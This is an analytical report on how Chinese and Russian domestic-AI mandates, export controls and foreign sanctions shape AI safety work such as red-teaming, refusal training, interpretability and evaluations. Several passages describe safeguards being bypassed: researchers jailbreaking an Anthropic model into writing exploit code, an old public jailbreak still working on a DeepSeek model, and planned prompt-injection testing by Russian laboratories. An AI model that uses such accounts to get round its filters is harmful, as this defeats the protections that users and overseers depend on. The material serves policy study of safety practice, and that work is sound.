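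China has pressed companies to use domestic AI chips mostly through instructions, which are harder to trace than published laws. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only domestic AI chips. A university that relies on public computing centres can't avoid the data-centre rule by renting Nvidia chips abroad, as a private company can.

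The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a confidential Chinese directive, Document 79, gave state-owned companies until 2027 to replace foreign software. The registration system has a similar effect on chatbots, because a company can't build a public service on an unregistered model. Apple is reportedly using Alibaba's Qwen for Apple Intelligence in China, although Asia Society says the extent is still unconfirmed.

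Russia's older domestic-technology rules cover software in general. The AI law of July 2026 extends the same approach to models, and CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026) lists the state's technological independence among the law's aims. FSTEC's security rules for AI in state systems apply separately.

### Sovereign and national models in Russia

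The law's two categories, sovereign and national models, differ in how much foreign technology they allow. According to RAPSI, a Russian company must develop a sovereign model at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training. The developer of a national model must also be Russian, but may use foreign components, even another company's large model, if they are openly licensed. Both kinds of model must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country.

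SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026), written while the law was still a bill, places Sber in the sovereign category and Yandex in the national one. That fits what is known about their models, since Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen weights.

The government will decide where organisations may use only these two kinds of model. For banks and other financial companies, it needs the Bank of Russia's agreement. Kapranov (2026) reported in Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the government plans to start with important parts of the country's critical infrastructure. Kodachigov (2026) reported in *Отборная модель* that there would be no general ban on foreign models and that the rules would concern the state sector. Information systems that already use another model can keep it until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

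Developers don't have to apply for either status, but they have good reasons to. They could get preference in government purchasing and access to data from state information systems. The law also lets developers train sovereign and national models on freely accessible copyrighted works without asking the owners. Developers of other models don't get this protection, according to a news post on Linux.org.ru (2026) that quotes the relevant article of the law. A large Russian company that trains on web text would take a considerable legal risk if its model had neither status.

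### China's draft export controls

China's newest rules concern technology leaving the country. In July 2026, officials met AI companies to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE, which cites Reuters. The commerce ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Around the same time, the heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors from Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to close their models.

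The draft that followed on 16 October was much milder. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until 15 November. The commerce ministry's spokesperson (2026) explained how the controls would apply to different ways of taking AI abroad:

| Activity | Proposed treatment |
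|---|---|
| Selling access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Using technology that is already open-source or in a published paper | Outside the controls |
| Making AI technology open-source | Automatic licence |
| Joint research with foreign resources, or work on international standards | Automatic licence |
| Running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
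| Installing a restricted model on other servers abroad | Licence required |
| Exporting AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Exporting AI technology for generating and altering malicious code | Banned |

One part, a registration requirement, applied immediately. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of the 40 technologies to a foreign owner or license it for use abroad. They must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected value of the deal. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list.

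### Losing the safeguards of foreign models

A rule that excludes a foreign model also excludes its safety work. A Russian ministry using GigaChat gets Sber's filter and a model card without safety tests, whereas with Claude it would get Anthropic's refusal training, external filters and published test results. The mandates aren't the main cause of this loss, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia or China anyway.

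Mandates affect open-weight models more directly. T-Bank built its T-pro models on Qwen, so they may have kept some of Alibaba's refusal training. To qualify for sovereign status, the bank would have to train a new model without the foreign weights and do its own refusal training. This would be a loss if the bank did it badly, but if the bank did it well, it would have learned to use a safety technique that it had at most inherited before.

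Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, is free, understands Russian and could screen requests to a Russian chatbot. A developer of a national model could presumably use it if its licence allows. Sovereign models can contain only domestic components, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, but it is unclear whether officials would count a separate filter as part of the model. If they did, Sber would have to build its own filter, as it already does, and a smaller company might use a worse one or none at all.

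The mandates are much less likely to exclude testing tools, because these don't become part of the product. A tester can attack GigaChat with Nvidia's Garak on a laptop and leave no foreign code in the finished system. Russian security specialists still recommended Garak in 2026, four years after Decree No. 166. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai both test models with foreign software. If the mandates were displacing foreign safety tools, Russian and Chinese testing would be among the first places where the change would be expected to appear.

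### Moving safety research to Huawei chips

Researchers write most AI code in PyTorch, a free library that turns general instructions into operations for a particular chip. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch uses a software layer called CUDA. Huawei has its own layer, CANN, and an adapter that connects PyTorch to it. Simple programs may need few changes to run on Huawei's chips. But programmers often write special routines to speed up code on Nvidia's chips, and someone has to rewrite or replace these for Huawei's.

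The effect of these mandates depends on the technique. Most red-teaming and evaluation software sends text to a model over a network and reads the reply, so a jailbreak test works as before once the model runs on a Huawei chip. Fine-tuning a model to find out how dangerous it could become requires training code, but a developer that trains on Huawei chips has already adapted most of that code.

Interpretability tools take more work to move to domestic chips. Researchers have to record a model's intermediate values, but the fastest programs for running models often merge several steps and never store them. Training a sparse autoencoder on billions of these values is also slow without special routines. OpenAI's public code for its Top-K autoencoders, for example, includes routines written in Triton, a language OpenAI designed for graphics chips. A team moving this code to Huawei's chips would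 have to find equivalents or accept slower training.

There is good evidence that adapting to domestic chips takes a lot of engineering work. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 for Asia Society, heard repeatedly that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. He counts engineers' time and computing power among the main losses from the chip shortage. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, with official encouragement, had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems.

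But Graylin writes that Chinese companies' frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. His colleague Paul Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to shift work to domestic chips gradually, starting with running models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and moving the main training runs last.

That order matters for safety because developers teach refusals through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they have to run a model to test it. Safety teams could therefore start using Huawei chips before the colleagues who do the main training. They would also have to check that a model behaves the same on Huawei and Nvidia chips. Developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply on a particular chip, and compression can change how often it refuses, so testing the uncompressed version on Nvidia hardware wouldn't be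 enough.

A rough comparison of Z.ai and Moonshot gives little support to the idea that adapting to domestic chips has held back safety work. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips, while Moonshot has allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. If adapting to domestic hardware left little room for safety, Z.ai should have done less than Moonshot. Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, which fits that expectation, but two months later it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 over safety concerns, and its staff then helped write the framework for open-weight models. Two companies are too few to settle the question, especially since Z.ai may have done most of its work on other chips.

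### Is there too little computing power for tests?

Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that a company short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on safety, including testing. They blamed American restrictions. A Chinese instruction not to buy available Nvidia chips would have the same effect if domestic chips couldn't fill the gap.

The argument is reasonable, but the people who make it want access to more chips, and Z.ai's own choices are evidence against it. The company ran GLM-5.3 on 869 ExploitGym tasks for up to six hours each, or as many as 5,214 hours in total. A basic refusal test needs far less compute. With 30 malicious requests and 30 jailbreaks, as in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, trying each request alone and with every jailbreak takes 30 × 31 = 930 attempts, most of which need only a short answer. A company with enough compute for ExploitGym has enough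 for this test, but Z.ai published its ExploitGym score and no refusal rate.

A shortage of computing power could matter more for demanding tests. A developer that wants to find out what a determined attacker could do might fine-tune several versions of a model and give each many attempts at a long attack. Large sparse autoencoders also need a lot of computing power. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave models only one attempt at each hacking puzzle, perhaps to save computing power or just to keep the comparison simple.

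State laboratories and universities are probably more exposed to the mandates than private developers, because they depend more on public computing centres and can't rent foreign capacity as easily. Triolo expects state-backed clouds, state-owned companies and laboratories that need entirely domestic technology to be among the first users of Huawei's newest system, which links up to 8,192 chips. Their exposure is a concern because public institutions do much of the safety research that Chinese companies neglect.

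Chinese safety papers have nevertheless increased steeply since 2023, while the pressure to use domestic chips was also increasing. Researchers might have published even more without that pressure, and many safety papers need only small models. But a serious chip shortage should have had some visible effect on the number of papers.

Russia's AI law may not force developers to port their code, since RAPSI's account of it mentions no requirement to use Russian chips. Parliament also rejected a proposal for state-run cloud platforms and data centres where companies could train national models. Белый (2026) reports in *Промпт перемен* that the government instead plans easier terms for renting data centres. If this makes computing power cheaper, developers could spend the savings on more tests, but nothing obliges them to.

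### Do national benchmarks displace foreign ones?

A company with a small safety team may concentrate on the test it has to pass, since engineers who are writing questions about national unity have less time to work on biological weapons risks. China's registration standard requires thousands of test questions and regular updates, and developers told Graylin that they find the existing rules burdensome.

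Domestic-technology mandates are only partly to blame for this. China tests chatbots for political content to control information, and would presumably do so even if every chatbot ran on an American model. The mandate adds to the effect only by limiting public services to registered Chinese models.

Developers still use foreign benchmarks. DeepSeek and Z.ai report results on American ones, and Russia's MERA benchmark includes questions borrowed from Anthropic. National tests seem to take up safety staff's time without cutting them off from foreign methods.

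Russia's new tests may take up more of that time than China's do, because nobody has worked out how to score them. SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (2026) says the main unsolved problem is turning ideas such as civic-mindedness, justice and historical memory into measurable criteria. A developer that doesn't know what counts as a correct answer may keep retraining its model to be sure of passing.

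### Do the export rules keep safety results in China?

Ordinary safety research can still leave China. The controls don't apply to published papers or existing open-source code, and the commerce ministry promises to license new open-source releases almost as soon as companies apply. A foreign institute could also test a Chinese model through its API without a licence.

Closer cooperation could be harder. Suppose Z.ai wanted Britain's AISI to examine the weights of an unreleased model for signs of deception. If the model contained restricted technology, sharing the weights would count as licensing that technology for use abroad, and Z.ai would have to register first. The automatic licence for joint research might cover the project, but Z.ai would still have to tell the ministry who would receive the model and why. A cautious company might offer API access instead, which is enough for jailbreak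 tests but not for interpretability.

Research on hacking carries the greatest risk. To check whether a company can detect an AI-driven attack, testers may build a system that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection. The same system would be useful to a criminal, and the draft would ban its export. The spokesperson mentioned exceptions for joint research and standards but none for defensive testing. The ministry has set technical limits for most of the listed technologies, so the effect will depend on whether a typical test system exceeds them. Tools that researchers have already published would remain available.

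The ban could also improve safety. If officials decided that a model's ability to write malicious code made the model itself a banned technology, no company could legally publish its weights for foreign users. China would then have a binding limit on a dangerous capability, which its registration test doesn't set. It would be an odd safety rule, because it would cover only models that foreigners could obtain and not a closed model sold at home. The easy licences for open-source releases suggest that the ministry doesn't intend to use the ban this way.

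In the first weeks, the rules don't seem to have delayed releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. The news came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The account also said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). State media had an obvious reason to reassure foreign customers, but Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, as planned.

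EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) links the proposed controls to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. But the model's weights had been online since August, so the exemption for published technology should cover them. Safety publications also continued. In November, Concordia AI released its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the framework it had written with Z.ai. These documents don't show whether any company quietly withheld a model or tool from foreign researchers, which would be the more likely harm.

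### How a mandate can require safety tests

Governments that insist on domestic models gain power over the companies that make them. A Russian ministry is unlikely to get OpenAI to change a model, but it can refuse to buy GigaChat until Sber changes it. Russia's draft procedure for granting sovereign and national status would use this power.

SecurityLab, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reports that under the procedure a developer would first test its own model with a common risk-based method, then submit the results with a description of the model's architecture and filters. An accredited laboratory would review them and could run its own checks. Its experts would try to make the model break its own rules through prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in the model's input. The laboratory would report to a government commission, and the digital ministry would make the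 final decision. For models in state information systems, FSTEC and the FSB security service carry out separate security checks.

This would go further than anything Sber or Yandex has disclosed about red-teaming its models. Outsiders would attack the model and learn how its filters work, and the developer could lose a commercially valuable official status if the result was bad. On the scale from known to binding, red-teaming in Russia would come close to binding, although a developer could still release a model that failed. The requirement that sovereign models be reproducible could also help, because a company that keeps its training data, code and settings in order can more easily trace harmful behaviour to its cause.

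The tests would cover little that is relevant to frontier risk. The planned benchmarks measure whether answers respect Russian law and traditional values. Questions about the law could include requests for help with explosives or hacking, but the laboratories would check only whether the model refuses, as in China's registration test. There is no sign that they would test for deception or resistance to shutdown.

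The procedure may still improve. In August 2026, government agencies were discussing the detailed rules, and the experts Vedomosti interviewed wanted a fixed set of test questions, reproducible results and retesting after each update. Without retesting, a company could get its status with a cautious model and replace it with a more capable one a month later. The relevant parts of the law take effect in March 2027, so the plan can't yet have changed much about how Russian developers work.

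China can already keep a public chatbot off the market, a power Russia is still creating, and it has better testers than Russia. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable institution for evaluating frontier models, but he found little public evidence that it can demand access to companies' models before release or that its results affect regulators' decisions. If the internet regulator made the laboratory's hacking and biology tests part of registration, every company with a public chatbot would have to submit its model to them. The domestic mandate would make such a rule easier to enforce because all the suppliers would be within reach of Chinese law.

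A mandate can also make officials reluctant to fail a model. If Sber is the only large developer that qualifies for sovereign status, rejecting GigaChat would leave the government with no sovereign model for the systems that are supposed to use one. The digital ministry would have to admit that its policy had no working product, and Sber would know this when negotiating over the test. China has more developers, so its regulators can reject one model and still have several others. In Russia, the exemption until 2032 makes rejection somewhat easier, because existing systems can keep their current models while a developer fixes the one that failed.

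## Do foreign restrictions and competition explain more than the mandates?

Commercial incentives seem to explain more than the mandates, while foreign restrictions explain little. The restrictions mostly keep foreign products, chips and money away from Chinese and Russian developers, who can still read the papers and use the free code. Rivalry between countries may explain some of the secrecy about biological weapons. It doesn't explain why so few companies publish a frontier safety framework, since doing so gives away no secrets.

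Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Foreign restrictions | The most heavily restricted companies do the least safety work |
| Secrecy between rivals | Techniques that reveal dangerous capabilities spread least |
| Pressure to win a race | Companies close to the frontier cut the most corners |
| Commercial incentives | Companies everywhere adopt what improves their products or what customers and regulators demand |
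| Domestic-technology mandates | Companies outside sovereign ecosystems disclose clearly more |

### Models that China and Russia can't buy

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A Chinese company could no longer get around the ban through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. The rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and The Decoder describes it as the first of its kind at a major American AI company. Anthropic was concerned that foreign subsidiaries could use its technology to advance military applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms*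 (2025).

These bans block a product and the filters that come with it, but they could also hinder safety work, because developers use strong models to write test questions, grade answers and serve as baselines. But Chinese developers have continued to use American models for this work. DeepSeek had GPT-4o label R1's answers, Alibaba used GPT-4 to write safety examples, and Z.ai was still using an OpenAI model as a grader in August 2026. Alibaba used its own Qwen models, however, to produce the more than one million labels it needed for its guard model.

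Z.ai's record also contradicts the prediction. In January 2025, the American government added the company, then called Zhipu, to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. Z.ai has since done more on safety than most Chinese developers. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and helped write the framework for open-weight models.

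The effects of foreign bans and domestic mandates are hard to separate because both push Chinese businesses toward Chinese models. Free Malaysia Today notes that the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of Chinese models. A Chinese business that uses Qwen may be following an official instruction or may have no lawful way to buy GPT.

The bans also take away a possible reward for adopting safety practices. A Chinese company can't regain access to Claude by publishing a safety framework or letting outsiders test its models, because the ban depends on who owns the company.

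### The American order of June 2026

The US government briefly went much further. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected partners in cyberdefence. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

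The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software flaws, and in one case it wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same when Anthropic later tested them. If so, the order kept nothing from Chinese developers that they didn't already have, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

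The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for security problems itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. Moonshot's Randy Xia counted from this relaunch when he argued that Kimi K3 had come out too soon after Fable to be a copy.

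The order changed little for Chinese and Russian developers, who already had no lawful access. It could have done more harm to safety research in friendly countries. Britain's AISI had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the order would have barred British staff from continuing. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that sending a request to a controlled model or letting a foreign employee use it can count as an export. An American university could therefore have broken the rules by asking a Chinese doctoral student to test the model.

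Anthropic meanwhile disclosed useful safety knowledge in its account of the episode. It explained that it deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this safety margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only those requests, not the dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

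The company also proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much new capability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. DeepSeek could apply these criteria to the old public jailbreak that still worked on V4 Pro in spring 2026. It would score high for being easy to find, and its score for new capability would depend on what V4 Pro could do that other free models couldn't.

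### Sanctions and research ties

Sanctions probably matter more in Russia. In April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States froze Sber's American assets and banned Americans from doing business with the bank. Britain froze its assets too. An American evaluator would need a licence to test Sber's GigaChat for a fee, whereas DeepSeek could hire Concordia AI. The sanctions make outside testing harder, but they don't stop Sber from testing its own models or publishing the results. Neither government imposed such sanctions on Yandex in 2022, yet it discloses even less than Sber.

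Russian universities also lost partners. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped found Skoltech near Moscow, ended the partnership the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the American government sanctioned Skoltech that August. Yet Skoltech researchers later used sparse autoencoders, a method that American laboratories popularised after the partnership ended.

Restrictions have occasionally affected scientific exchange. In May 2019, the IEEE, an American engineering society, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. American export controls generally exempt published research, so a Chinese or Russian engineer can lawfully read almost everything American laboratories publish about safety.

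| Restriction | What it blocks | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to serve China and Russia | Lawful use of American models and their filters | Papers, system cards and free test software |
| Order of June 2026 | Two Anthropic models, for less than three weeks | Anthropic's descriptions of its safeguards |
| Limits on chip exports | Computing power, including for large tests | Tests that need little computing power |
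| Sanctions on Sber | Paid testing by American and British organisations | Published research and free code |
| Sanctions on Skoltech | Joint programmes and exchanges | Published research and free code |
| Limits on conferences and peer review | Personal contact and informal advice | The finished papers |

Only the limits on joint work and conferences block safety knowledge directly. Their effect is hard to measure because researchers rarely record the advice they didn't get. China, at least, seems to have lost little this way until recently. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers and has kept that position. But Americans write most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author, and the comparison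 leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

### Why the United States shared nuclear locks

Governments may also hold back safety knowledge because it reveals something about a dangerous technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this problem in nuclear weapons, where the United States has shared some safety technology with rivals and withheld the rest.

Ding's best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for the lock with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on Ding's work, say this happened because both sides clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

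Later locks were more sophisticated and more closely tied to the warhead's design, and in the 1990s American officials declined to share them with China. Sharing this kind of technology takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by working together, as well as drawings. Ding argues in his 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer* that scientists share such knowledge only when close technical cooperation has built trust (discussed in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*).

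That trust can disappear quickly. American and Russian specialists exchanged nuclear security techniques from 1994 to 2005. A similar exchange with China began in 1994 but ended in 1999, amid American accusations of nuclear espionage.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of the locks to AI, arguing that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer because AI accidents can cross borders. If Ding's theory holds for AI, simple techniques such as refusal training should reach China and Russia easily. Techniques that depend on experience, such as getting a model to show its full ability in a hacking test, should spread more slowly.

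The evidence only partly fits this. Chinese developers have copied and improved simple methods such as guard models. But sparse autoencoders are complicated, and they reached Fudan University within about a year of Anthropic's first major paper on them. OpenAI had published its method and code, so the Fudan team didn't need to spend months in an American laboratory. Z.ai is also quite skilled at getting high hacking scores out of its own models.

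There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison:

- Ding's theory rests on a handful of cases in which the United States was the country deciding whether to share.
- Governments controlled nuclear weapons and could order their scientists to share or stay silent, while private companies develop most AI safety techniques and publish many of them.
- A nuclear lock doesn't make the explosion any bigger. Safety training can make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to build better chatbots.
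- Safer technology may also encourage wider use. A country that trusts its locks might keep more weapons ready to fire, and a company that trusts its filters might sell a more dangerous model.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues turn the question of secrecy into a practical test. They ask whether joint research would push forward dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They apply these four questions to four kinds of safety work:

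| Area | Example | Main risks | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival builds in a way to cheat | Better |
| Protocols | Frontier safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents | Countries shape the standards to their own advantage | Better |
| Infrastructure | Shared test software or a joint computing centre | A partner tampers with the system or uses it for something else | Worse |
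| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking or biology skills | A partner learns how to bring out dangerous abilities | Worse |

Evaluations are sensitive because testers try to get the best performance out of a model. The phrase "think step by step" once raised models' scores on many tasks, and anyone who learned it from a test could use it to improve a product. Someone who wants to build a dangerous model could also use a test as a target. To judge whether AI threatens a country's power grid, testers may need to know where the grid is weak.

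Verification can avoid some of these problems if both sides agree beforehand on what inspectors may see. The Open Skies Treaty did this for military observation flights by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools publicly and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make hidden ways to cheat easier to discover.

The spread of safety techniques to Chinese and Russian companies mostly doesn't fit the theory that secrecy is the main barrier. Under that theory, frontier safety frameworks should have spread first and hacking tests last, since the American frameworks are free to read and contain few technical secrets. Yet Chinese companies publish detailed hacking scores, and none seems to have published a framework of its own. Biology fits the theory better, since Chinese companies have published almost nothing on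 it, but the lack of commercial benefit could also explain that.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't identify the best areas for cooperation and that they examine its risks without measuring its benefits. The safest projects could also be the least useful. A joint glossary of AI incidents would carry almost no risk, but a joint test might reveal that a model about to be released has a serious flaw.

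The paper also has a mostly Western perspective. All its contributors list institutions in North America or Europe, so it can't show what Chinese or Russian officials consider too sensitive to share. Two of them work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Western and Chinese scientists and so has some interest in the view that cooperation is possible. Low technical risk also doesn't make an agreement politically easy. The paper warns that countries use standards to favour their own companies.

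### Does a race leave less room for safety?

Competition could reduce safety work even if nobody kept secrets. In game-theoretic models of technology races, rivals who learn that they are close may cut safety sharply to win, while those who are far apart compete less. By that reasoning, Moonshot and Z.ai should be more careless than Sber and Yandex, which have little chance of overtaking OpenAI. But Moonshot and Z.ai changed releases because of hacking risks, and the two Russian companies have disclosed no comparable step.

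Competition probably weakens promises to pause development, because a company that paused alone would lose customers to its competitors. But it explains the scarcity of binding safety policies better than it explains missing test results, because a company can publish a refusal rate without delaying anything.

There is also little historical evidence that rivals must neglect safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that American nuclear researchers devised the first methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. It argues that people now use talk of an AI arms race with China to justify abandoning such methods. If that is right, the race is partly an excuse for choices companies and governments would like to make anyway.

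China has combined rivalry with safety in other industries. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that he found China's "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power puzzling. Incentives may partly explain the aviation record, because a Chinese airline that wants to fly abroad has to satisfy foreign regulators, and a crash is impossible to hide. A Chinese developer can release a model online worldwide without foreign approval, and nobody may notice if the model helps a criminal.

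### Safety costs money and customers

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows that safeguards can take staff from other work and frustrate customers. In the month before the launch, the company moved people from other teams to double the number working on safeguards. Many users complained that the filters blocked too much. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a change that it says hurt its standing with customers. The filter it added after the government's order stops the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

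A Chinese company that competes on price and convenience has good reason to avoid delaying releases for safety tests. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, or about 95 per company. A single safety team would need more than three and a half years to test 95 models at two weeks each. Many of those models are small or closely related, so a company could test only the most capable ones, but even that would take time from a short product cycle. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just 59 days after it released GLM-5.2, and its planned two-week delay was almost a quarter of that period.

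Publishing weights is also a business strategy. A company gives its model away to attract developers, then earns money from hosting, cloud services or more advanced products. The strategy works best when the weights arrive early and are easy to use. External filters bring the company few benefits. Publishing honest safety results may even hurt it, since customers would learn how easily someone can misuse a model that the company can't recall.

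Chinese safety teams also seem to be small or new, although outsiders have few figures. ByteDance set up its department for advanced AI risks only in October 2026. A manager with few people is likely to prioritize the tests that regulators require.

Customers and regulators in both countries mostly ask for things like AI agents that resist hijacking, politically acceptable content and secure data. Companies have adopted methods that meet these demands but neglected tests for deception, which nobody pays for or requires.

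American companies respond to pressure in much the same way. Within three weeks of the government's order, Anthropic had built a new filter and promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, more staff for joint research and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic was already doing far more on safety than its competitors, so the order didn't create its concern for safety. But the episode shows how quickly a developer can act when someone who can stop its sales demands a change, and China's internet regulator has the same power over chatbots.

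### Companies without China's or Russia's mandates

Safety disclosure can be poor even when companies face no mandates. France's Mistral and America's xAI can buy Nvidia chips, hire foreign researchers and use foreign software, yet both finished below Z.ai and Alibaba in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. If mandates were the main cause of poor disclosure, companies that don't face them should disclose noticeably more.

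The comparison isn't perfect. Mistral also benefits from European governments' desire for their own technology, though not from rules as strict as China's or Russia's. xAI has published a safety framework, though one with little practical force, while Z.ai and Alibaba have not. The index also covers much more than disclosure. And two companies are too few to rule out that mandates make a reluctant developer slightly worse.

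Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates have both published frontier safety frameworks, although their governments also promote domestic AI models. Unlike Chinese and Russian developers, both companies are still welcome to buy from and work with American companies. G42 in particular needs the US government's permission to buy advanced chips, which gives it a strong reason to look responsible. This suggests that foreign pressure can help spread safety practices when a company has something to gain by adopting them.

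Differences among Chinese developers are also too large for the mandates to explain. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek work under the same national rules but handled the hacking skills of their recent models very differently, so their managers' choices matter too.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may be the unusual group, rather than the Chinese companies. The founders of all three talked about catastrophic risks from AI early on and hired people who shared the concern. That can't be the whole explanation, because Elon Musk has warned about the same risks for years and his company, xAI, isn't in the group. The three companies also have large safety teams, long relationships with government testers and employees who complain publicly when standards slip, none of which another company can copy from a paper.

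### The bridges that still work

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest link between Chinese and Western scientists. Led by Yoshua Bengio, it reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, along with the European Union and the United Nations. The report spreads knowledge of safety techniques but doesn't recommend that any company use them.

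Scientists also meet in unofficial talks, which can cover subjects that diplomats avoid. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in 2024, Western and Chinese academics proposed joint work on verification. Such talks have no power over companies, but they let researchers learn what the other side takes seriously.

Concordia AI goes further by working directly with developers. It has written frameworks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai, tested a model for DeepSeek and brought foreign researchers to Shanghai. Its founder, Brian Tse, also contributed to a 2020 paper on how developers could prove their claims about AI. His co-authors included Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR. Personal connections like these can spread practical advice that papers leave out. But connections that depend on one organisation could easily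 break, especially if either government becomes suspicious of its foreign contacts.

Official dialogue between China and the United States has been much narrower. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their 2023 summit, and officials held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CEPA, a think tank, calls this agreement a surprise. It covers one of the worst possible uses of AI but doesn't help developers test chatbots.

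Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. The nuclear agreement is an example of coordination. Britain and the United States collaborate. Their institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and both countries belong to an international network of AI safety institutes that has run joint trials. China isn't a member, so its testers miss the chance to learn by working alongside British and American testers. Chinese testers can still use the British institute's free software, as the Shanghai lab does.

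Russia has far fewer connections than China. Britain invited China but not Russia to the first AI safety summit in 2023, and Russia isn't among the countries behind the International AI Safety Report. It doesn't seem to have an organisation like Concordia AI that works with both domestic developers and Western safety researchers. The United Nations is one of the few remaining channels. Its AI advisory body, which sat in 2023 and 2024, included two Chinese members and Anna Abramova of MGIMO, Russia's diplomatic university.

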